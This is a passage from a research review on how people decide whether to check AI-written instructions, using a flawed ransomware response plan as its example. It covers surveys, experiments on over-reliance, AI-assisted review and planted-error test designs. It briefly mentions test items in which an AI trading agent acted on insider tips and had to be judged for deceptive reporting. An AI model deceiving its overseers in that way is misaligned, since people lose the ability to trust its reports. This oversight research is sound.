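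Uncertain wording would help most if it appeared only where the model lacked a fact. If step 3 included a note that the model had no information on which backups predate the break-in, the office manager would know to get help with that step. The same caution on all seven steps would lower the manager's trust in the whole plan without showing which step is wrong.

Links to CISA's advice could show readers that the restart in step 2 is wrong, but they would also make step 4 more believable, because the agency's checklist has the same gap.

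The numbered list most resembles the plain step-by-step format, which made errors easier to locate but no easier to detect. If the office manager is already suspicious, the list might help them tell a specialist which step looks wrong.

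## When readers decide to check

To check for most of the errors in the office manager's plan, a reader has to look something up, run a trial or consult a specialist. Each of these takes time, so the reader has to decide whether a check is worth making. In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Georgia Tech's Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, says that people often skip vetting AI answers and weigh the drawbacks of vetting against its benefits.

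### The checking inequality

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error if there is one, *H* is the harm from following the wrong step, and *C* is the cost of the check. *H* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work. The inequality is a simplification. It assumes that a reader who finds an error avoids the harm, and it ignores the chance that a check talks the reader out of a correct step.

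Step 2, for example, restarts the server before copying its memory. The numbers in this example are invented. Looking the step up on CISA's ransomware page takes 10 minutes. Because the page also contains the words "Power down devices", a hurried reader has only a 50% chance of seeing the problem. Losing the memory adds 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to the investigators' work. If the office manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the step is wrong, the look-up saves an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 12 minutes, slightly more than the 10 it takes. At 1% it saves an expected 6 minutes, and the manager should skip it.

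The answer also depends on whether employees' idle time is counted. If all forty employees sit idle until the server is back, a 10-minute delay wastes 400 minutes of working time. The look-up is then worthwhile only if the manager thinks the step is at least 67% likely to be wrong.

Readers don't know the true value of *p*, so they must act on an estimate, and experience is a poor guide when errors are subtle. Suppose the manager follows all 45 steps of the plan without checking any. Five are wrong (11%), but only the missing menu item in step 6 is obvious straight away. To the manager, only one step in 45 seems to have failed, or about 2%. At that rate, the look-up for step 2 would barely save more time than it takes, whereas at the true rate it would save about 67 minutes on average. *PA-User* (2026), a computer model of people reading AI-generated text, builds in the same problem by assuming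 that its simulated users learn less about a source's reliability from items they accept unchecked than from items they verify.

### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population. The survey included an open question about whether people check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

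The most common method was to compare the result with other sources, usually through a search engine, which 25% mentioned. Some people opened the links the AI provided, and a few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. People said they checked because they distrusted AI, had seen it make mistakes, or would be embarrassed to pass on something wrong. The reasons for not checking correspond closely to the terms of the inequality. Some people said their tasks were unimportant (low *H*), some trusted the AI (low *p*), and some thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI (high *C*). One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

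About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This would not help with a subtly wrong instruction, because such an instruction looks fine. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern.

The 75% figure probably overstates useful checking. It covers only people who answered the question, and for some of them "checking" meant looking over the grammar or tone. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The two figures are compatible, since someone who checks most of the time could be counted in both.

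For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A break-in is both urgent and high-stakes, so we can't predict from these accounts whether an office manager would check more or less.

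Some interviewees had deliberately stopped checking. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped, like the one who discovered that an article cited by the AI did not exist and said the failure "snapped me out of it". Interviews can't capture the lapses that nobody noticed, which matter most when errors are subtle.

### What people do when researchers watch

Fewer studies observe people checking than survey them about it. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a design for logging how people verify AI-written material that contains invented citations, with and without time pressure. The most detailed observations so far come from the second part of Dissanayake and colleagues' research, in which 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each used an AI coding agent on six short tasks.

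In two of the six tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic tests provided with the task did not detect. The instructions explained that passing these tests did not guarantee a correct program. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Of the 71 such tasks with a recorded outcome, the number that reached each stage was:

| Stage | Tasks |
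|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 (92%) |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 (56%) |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 (49%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 (42%) |
| Fixed it | 26 (37%) |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%). Nearly everyone checked, but about half the time the check could not have revealed the defect (*d* was zero). For example, one task's program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task could not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

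Despite their useless checks, participants usually remained confident. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of that difference must be the time spent making the repair. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but both groups were small.

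Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They ran an extra check on about 92% of tasks in both halves, so they got better at choosing checks and interpreting what they showed. Practice may explain some of the gain.

An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If it holds for written procedures, the missing menu item in step 6 would make the office manager more careful about step 7, but not much more careful about later steps.

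All 36 participants could program, and they could test the agent's work as often as they liked without risk. An office manager with one server has neither advantage.

### What changes the decision

People rely less on a tool after watching it fail, but the adjustment can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five visibly failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

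If new diagrams were as likely to succeed as the ones in the demonstration, someone who wanted the highest average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The four additional errors should have lowered the bid by 20 cents, but they lowered it by 6. This comparison is rough, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked the risk of losing money. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool and gave participants no option to check its work. Still, these errors were obvious, and subtle ones would presumably change people's beliefs even less.

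The bids were also below the calculated values in every group, so people can be too distrustful as well. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people used artificial advisers less than they could have.

A general warning about AI errors may have only a modest effect on *p*. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of the others. Among those who had noticed errors, the average estimated error rate was 24% with the warning and 21% without, a difference that was not significant.

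*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

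The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. In Study 4, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
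| | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Some loss of accuracy was expected because the study was designed to give wrong advice. But the participants with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. Answering more often would be sensible if the advice were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much in that case.

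The money helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and gave more correct answers when they had AI. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, apparently because they were too confident. With equal gains and losses, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so by their own estimate answering made sense. But they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI. Raising the stakes does not help much if people are badly wrong about *p*. The stake was also only ten cents, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

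Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a related experiment with 359 people. Participants who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

**Who seems to have made the error.** *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which checking took almost no effort. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with its five answers already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10 attributed to either "a colleague" or "an AI". The fair score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The teachers then gave their own score.

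When the proposed score was too harsh, the teachers' scores differed from the fair score by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal seemed to come from a colleague and 1.58 points if it seemed to come from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, fields and regions, the error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the proposed score was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, and the difference was not significant. In all four groups, about half or more of the original three-point error remained on average, although the teachers only had to count the correct answers.

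Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems more competent. Their evidence is weak, because the teachers in the study rated the grader's competence only after giving their own score, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the AI label raised or lowered those ratings when the grader was harsh. If strictness does make an AI seem more competent, readers might scrutinize a drastic step, such as restarting a server, less when it comes from an AI, but no one appears to have tested that.

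### Why "verify the output" is weak advice

Telling readers to verify AI output leaves the hard parts of the decision to them. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people preferred reminders to double-check over statements that AI makes mistakes, but some also wanted to know how to check.

The first difficulty is knowing which steps to check. At 10 minutes each, checking all 45 steps of the server plan would take seven and a half hours. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI tools in regulated firms, estimates how much of a tool's output a reviewer has to read to keep errors within a set limit. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer had to read everything, because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When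 the tool also had to verify its own work, the share fell only to 44%, and errors exceeded the limit.

Readers also need to know what counts as a check. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that people who don't know what a good answer looks like cannot judge one, and may not recognise a failure even after it happens. Comparing step 4 with CISA's checklist, for example, is a form of verification, but it cannot reveal the missing instruction about active sessions. More useful advice would name the step, the check and the result that should stop the reader: "After resetting the password, see whether a second device is still signed in. If it is, call the email provider before you continue."

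The economists Fahn and Li recommend something similar for AI-written software. They argue that more careful review cannot keep up with how fast AI produces code, and that teams should instead define in advance what counts as correct.

### Who carries the verification burden

*Verification burden* is Feigh's term for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Feigh explains that writers usually know when their work is finished, but people looking for errors don't know whether there are any, so they have no clear point at which to stop. Finding an error leads to a correction and another check, and people are less likely to correct mistakes that take more work to fix. A check that finds nothing can feel like wasted effort, which makes people less likely to check again.

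People may also misjudge how long all this takes. Feigh cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Current tools may well save time overall, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of *C*.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), which concerns university students, uses *judgement burden* for the expertise and effort that learners need to tell usable AI output from unusable output. It calls this burden regressive, meaning that it is heaviest for those who know least. In the inequality, a non-expert has a higher *C*, because each look-up takes longer, and a lower *d*, because the result is harder to interpret. Both make checking less worthwhile, so the readers who most need protection from errors can have the least reason to look for them. *The verification divide* describes a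 formal model in which people who are bad at verifying rationally delegate more and check less, and the quality of their work falls. It also describes a trial in Kenya in which an AI adviser raised the results of strong small-business owners by about 15% and lowered those of struggling owners, who could not filter out bad advice, by nearly 10%.

*AI Debt* notes that the person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who has to check the output. If a colleague generates the response plan in a minute and forwards it, the office manager has to do all the checking. If the plan goes to five branch offices, five managers may each repeat the same look-ups. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where every reader who wants to verify a text has to repeat the work, so saving each reader even a little effort adds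 up.

### Checking only some steps

Readers don't need to check everything, and skipping most checks may be the right decision. If a step has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, even a perfect check saves only 36 seconds on average. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating work to an AI.

This defence of selective checking requires the expected harm to be small, but even a rare error in a response plan can do a great deal of harm. It also requires a reasonable estimate of *p*, which readers tend to get wrong when they never find out about the errors they miss. They can often estimate *H* better. An office manager may not know which steps are doubtful, but can ask which ones would be impossible to undo. Those are the restart, the restore (which overwrites what is on the machine) and the delayed log export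 (steps 2, 3 and 5), and all three are wrong. Readers can also check more than one step with a single source, since CISA's ransomware page covers both the restart and the expiring logs.

Selecting steps by harm would miss the error in step 4, because resetting a password seems safe and is easy to repeat.

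## Whether AI assistance helps readers find errors

A reader who cannot tell which steps need checking could ask an AI model for help. The help can take several forms, and some leave more of the judgement to the reader than others. For step 3 of the server plan, which restores the most recent backup, the office manager might get any of these:

| Form of help | What the manager sees | How it could help | How it could mislead |
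|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer | Another model's version: "Restore the last backup made before the break-in" | The difference shows that the step is open to question | Both models may make the same error, and their agreement looks like confirmation |
| Written critique | A comment: "This backup may contain the intruder's program" | It names the problem | A comment about a problem that doesn't exist may lead the manager to change a correct step |
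| Arguments for both sides | A case for the newest backup and a case for an older one | The manager sees a reason against the plan | The wrong side may have the more convincing case |
| Smaller questions | "When did the intruder get in?" "Which backups are older than that?" | Each is easier to answer than whether the step is right | The question that matters may be missing |
| Highlighting | Step 3 in orange | It draws attention to the step | Steps without colour look safe |

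### More right answers, fewer corrections

The largest test of such help so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), covers second answers and smaller questions. It collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each question got three judgements without help and three with each kind of help. The questions came from eight collections and had known answers. Some were about facts or logic puzzles, and others asked whether an AI had deceived someone or whether a household robot should carry out a task.

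In one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and raters did not know which one the model preferred. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The rater answered the rest and could change the model's answers. The researchers then took the most common answer among the three raters.

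Raters' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But the results differed by whether the model had answered the same question correctly by itself. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. On questions that the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with candidate answers and 11.5 with smaller questions.

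Converting these percentages into right answers per 1,000 questions shows how the average hides the two effects:

| Kind of help | Questions | Right without help | Right with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| | 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| | All 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |
| Smaller questions | 634 that Gemini got right | 493 | 565 | +72 |
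| | 366 that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| | All 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

Raters with help therefore corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors. Leaning towards the model makes sense if the only aim is to get as many answers right as possible, since someone who always copied Sonnet would have scored 65.3%, more than any of the three groups. But the office manager's plan already contains the model's right answers, so a review adds value only by correcting the wrong ones.

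Showing raters the right answer did not ensure that they chose it. In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. Raters were asked whether the report was deceptive, and the answer in the key was "no". All three raters without help answered "no". The three who were shown candidate answers, with a case for each side, all chose "yes", though they were less confident on average than the unaided raters. This result was typical of the questions about deception. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time.

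Smaller questions could also fail in another way. Gemini's final answer to a question asking for a Danish film director was correct, but raters saw only the smaller questions. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and reached a different wrong director. In the collection on cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work again.

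The robot tasks are the part of the experiment most like a written procedure. Raters correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. However, they judged safe plans more accurately with help.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they do not establish what effect the help had. They collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. For the robot tasks, 11 people judged without help and made about 175 judgements each, while 43 people judged with smaller questions and made about 45 each. Some of the difference could come from the 11 people's extra practice or from who they happened to be.

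The classification of questions is also imperfect because it depends on how the model answered alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. This may be why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on the 300 web-search questions. Without those questions, candidate answers would have slightly raised overall accuracy. The web-search questions can't explain most of the lost corrections, however, because Sonnet got only about a fifth of them wrong.

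### Hard questions and missing ones

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less harm. *Complementarity* means that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can beat either alone. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions and recruited over 420 non-experts. They offered help only on the questions where their model, GPT-5-mini (2025), was least confident, and report results for 122 of those questions.

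On these questions, raters scored 28.4% without help and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So seeing the two answers didn't clearly help raters catch errors, but there was no sign that it made them less accurate. This may be because the questions were so hard that raters would have answered few of them correctly without help.

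Smaller questions raised accuracy by 10 points on facts that people could look up and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but accuracy was 0% on all three collections about deception. In those collections, the model had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Each figure rests on few questions, because the 122 questions came from eight collections, but the explanation for the failure is convincing.

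The office manager could have the same problem with step 4, which resets the passwords on the accounts the intruder used but leaves active sessions open. A model might split the step into "Which accounts did the intruder use?" and "Does each one have a new password?" The manager could answer both correctly without thinking about sessions.

### Arguments for both sides and online research

If seeing the AI's answer makes people less critical, seeing the case against it might counteract that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, they could question GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) for as long as they liked. They knew the model was right most of the time, and its answer was right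 for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they consulted the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. The group that read arguments for both sides reached 73% and the other group 69%, and the analysis found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. But when the model was wrong, the group that read the arguments was clearly more accurate. This result is promising, although it comes from an exploratory analysis in which each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. The probabilities this group gave for its answers were also less accurate overall than the other group's.

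Recchia and colleagues then looked at the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. An office manager could try this by asking in several ways how long the sign-in logs are kept. This would not expose an error that the model makes consistently, and the researchers expect better models to contradict themselves less.

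The second experiment gave people web access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions each, on similar subjects, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Everyone saw a reasoned answer to each question from GPT-4 (2023), which was right 75% of the time. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

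The lists did not help. People with a list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without one. In the first of two waves of participants, those with a list did slightly but significantly worse. The quality of the lists may be part of the reason, because experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

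More worryingly, participants' own research made them, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They stated their confidence before seeing the answer, after reading it and again after their research. The same thing happened in the second wave, in which each right answer earned a $15 bonus. The researchers attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that one of the AI's claims is true may wrongly take this as support for its conclusion.

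Looking things up helped somewhat, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But feeling surer after a search is poor evidence that a step is correct.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people with GPT-4's answer. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the results suggest that GPT-4's answer added little for people who were going to spend 20 minutes on research anyway.

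### Critiques and highlighting

Written critiques did better in an early experiment with experts. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on errors in computer programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code and record each one. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed programs, spending around 50 minutes on each. Some started with an empty review and others with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

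The contractors wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without them. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they found about as many bugs and reported fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution seems to have been removing false alarms. That takes expertise, and these contractors could read the code, run it and consult manuals. An office manager with ten comments on a response plan might not be able to tell which ones to delete. Asking for a more thorough critique makes this harder, because longer critiques tended to contain more invented problems as well as more real ones.

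Highlighting requires less effort from the reader. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, in which Accenture research staff used ChatGPT's output to write two company summaries. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 people took part. One group saw the output without colours. Another saw possible errors in orange and, in blue below the text, details from the prompt that the output had omitted. A third group also saw purple on passages that matched the prompt and other sources.

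MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the group without colours missed 31% more errors than the highlighted groups in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The difference was larger for omissions, of which people found 17% without highlighting, 54% with errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. The purple marks, the third colour, seem mainly to have added work. Staff who saw them took 43% longer than the group without colours on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while the two-colour group's times did not differ significantly from those of the group without colours.

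These results show what good highlighting could do, but the tool was hypothetical and people helped place the marks. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct passages. The researchers also deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article does not give separate results for them, so it is unclear whether highlighting made people more or less careful with unmarked text. The omissions were things the prompt had mentioned. A tool that compares a plan with its prompt would not detect the missing instruction about active sessions, because the office manager never asked for one.

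Participants in all three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, the MIT researcher behind the experiment, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It could just as well mean that the colours helped people find errors in that text without teaching them anything they could apply to other texts.

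Later experiments suggest that drawing attention to an error may not be enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts agreed less with the planted errors (an average score of 2.73) than with correct output (3.85), so they often saw that something was wrong. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

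*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests features meant to make people think before they accept an AI's plan for a writing task. Participants were generally less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors than on the two without.

### When help worked

The best evidence that AI can help people without making them less critical comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The groups averaged about 72 people each. The main results cover the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

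People who saw only an AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's own verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was correct, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. Showing arguments for both verdicts made no significant difference in either case, possibly because people ignored them.

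Evidence without a verdict therefore looks like the safest form of help, although the support for it is not overwhelming. It was the best of nine versions, and with that many comparisons, its lead may be partly luck. The advantage also disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and did better without help. In that round, showing them the verdict and the AI's confidence along with the reasoning made them less accurate overall. Few office managers get much practice at reviewing response plans, so they are probably more like the earlier raters.

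For step 2, an AI assistant could quote CISA's warning about powering devices down next to the instruction to restart, without saying whether the step is correct. The manager would still have to connect the two. For step 4, the assistant would need to quote the email provider's instructions on ending sessions rather than CISA's checklist.

Giving people reasons for and against an answer also has some support beyond the exploratory result in law and medicine. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tests this approach, called evaluative AI, with people reporting illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, the approach reduced both overreliance and severe errors, and it helped most with near-misses. This is encouraging for subtly wrong instructions, which are often close to the right step.

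Ordinary recommendations can still be worthwhile when the AI is much better than the reader. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. The AI assistant outperformed unaided people on every requirement they had to check. People who received its recommendations caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. In a response plan, though, one extra missed error could outweigh many small gains.

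People can also improve on an AI when they know something it doesn't. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after its first reply were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered what they knew and relied on the model for the rest. This strategy would do little to help an office manager with questions about computer memory, but it could help with questions about the firm, such as which phones receive company email or whether anyone has used an old backup successfully.

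The timing of the help may also matter. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but they have not tested this. The office manager could try it with little effort by marking the doubtful steps and writing down what they know about the firm's phones and backups before asking a second model.

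## How to measure detection with planted errors

Testing how well non-experts check AI-written security procedures would not be technically difficult. Researchers would take procedures they know to be correct, plant errors in some copies, and record which errors readers report. The design proposed below borrows mostly from studies that planted errors in scientific papers or computer programs and tested *AI reviewers* (language models asked to check a text for errors). Its methods for preparing the documents have therefore been tried more than its methods for testing people.

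### Readers and what they know

The readers should be people who might have to use such a plan, like office managers and school administrators. A comparison group of security specialists who read the same documents would show how much of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge.

Researchers also need to measure what each reader knows. Ma and colleagues used 28 self-rated items about experience and confidence. Ratings like these can rank people, but they can't show whether a reader knew the one fact that would have exposed an error. Researchers can check that with a short test. For the server plan, the test would cover what happens to working memory when a computer restarts, and whether a new password signs out a phone that is already signed in.

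Readers should take the test after reading the plan, because taking it beforehand would tell them where to look for errors. But a planted error may then teach them the wrong answer. Comparing their answers with those of a group that takes the test without reading a plan would show how often this happens.

With the test results, researchers can separate readers who lacked the necessary fact from readers who had it and didn't use it. The early Moses illusion experiments included a similar check. Readers who lacked the fact need an explanation or a specialist, while those who failed to use it might only need a prompt at the right step.

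### Clean documents

Each procedure should start as real output from a current model. Suppose the study uses procedures for 12 kinds of incident, with about 45 steps each. Before planting any errors, two security specialists check every step independently, and someone carries out the steps on a test system. They correct any errors they find.

If researchers don't check the guidance for errors it already contained, a reader who reports one will seem to have raised a false alarm. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into this problem after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nobody had assessed the papers' original flaws, so Litvak couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers' many other comments were right.

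Some of the documents that readers see should contain no errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without a planted defect. Depending on the model, the reviewers rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69. The models that found the most defects also rejected the most changes without a planted defect, so a test with only planted defects would have made them look better than they were. However, most of the reviewers' objections to the 69 changes were about real weaknesses, so researchers should check the supposedly error-free documents before the test.

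Every procedure has a clean version and several flawed ones, and each reader gets only one, because someone who saw two could find the error by comparing them. Each step chosen for a planted error should appear in its correct form for some readers and its wrong form for others. Researchers can then measure a false alarm rate for that step, which is the share of readers who object to its correct form. They need a rate for each step because some steps, such as one that tells the reader to wipe a disk, may attract objections whether or not they are right.

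The clean versions also make omissions easier to score. If 20% of readers say something about active sessions is missing when the instruction is absent, and 2% say so when it is present, the difference is good evidence that some readers detected the omission.

### Planting the errors

The most detailed method comes from Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*. They took 623 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, write errors in the following way:

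1. List the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, change one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds but the text still reads coherently.
3. Discard any change that announces its own error or just repeats a limitation the paper already admits.
4. Discard any change that a fresh copy of the model considers too easy to find.
5. Insert the remaining errors, ask another fresh copy to look for them, and discard those it finds.

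After these steps, 39% of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 remained. Graduate-level researchers then checked 59 errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%) valid.

A response plan's aims can take the place of a paper's claims. The server plan aims to preserve evidence, shut the intruder out and restore the files safely. Every planted error should defeat one of these aims, which rules out trivial slips. Since even a careful automated process produced some invalid errors, security specialists should approve each planted error.

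Filtering out easy errors is more questionable in a study of people. If researchers keep only the errors that a model or a group of pilot readers missed, the detection rate will depend on how strict the filter was. But without a filter, the test may be too easy to be informative. The AI reviewers found Litvak's first set of errors so easily that the set could not separate good reviewers from poor ones, and making it harder meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Researchers could reasonably compromise by removing only errors with a visible sign, such as broken grammar, and reporting results for easy and hard errors separately.

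The five types of error in the server example (contradiction, wrong order, wrong object, omission and outdated fact) should appear equally often, so that researchers get enough data on each. To plant an omission, researchers must also remove later references to the missing step, because a leftover reference makes the omission only partial.

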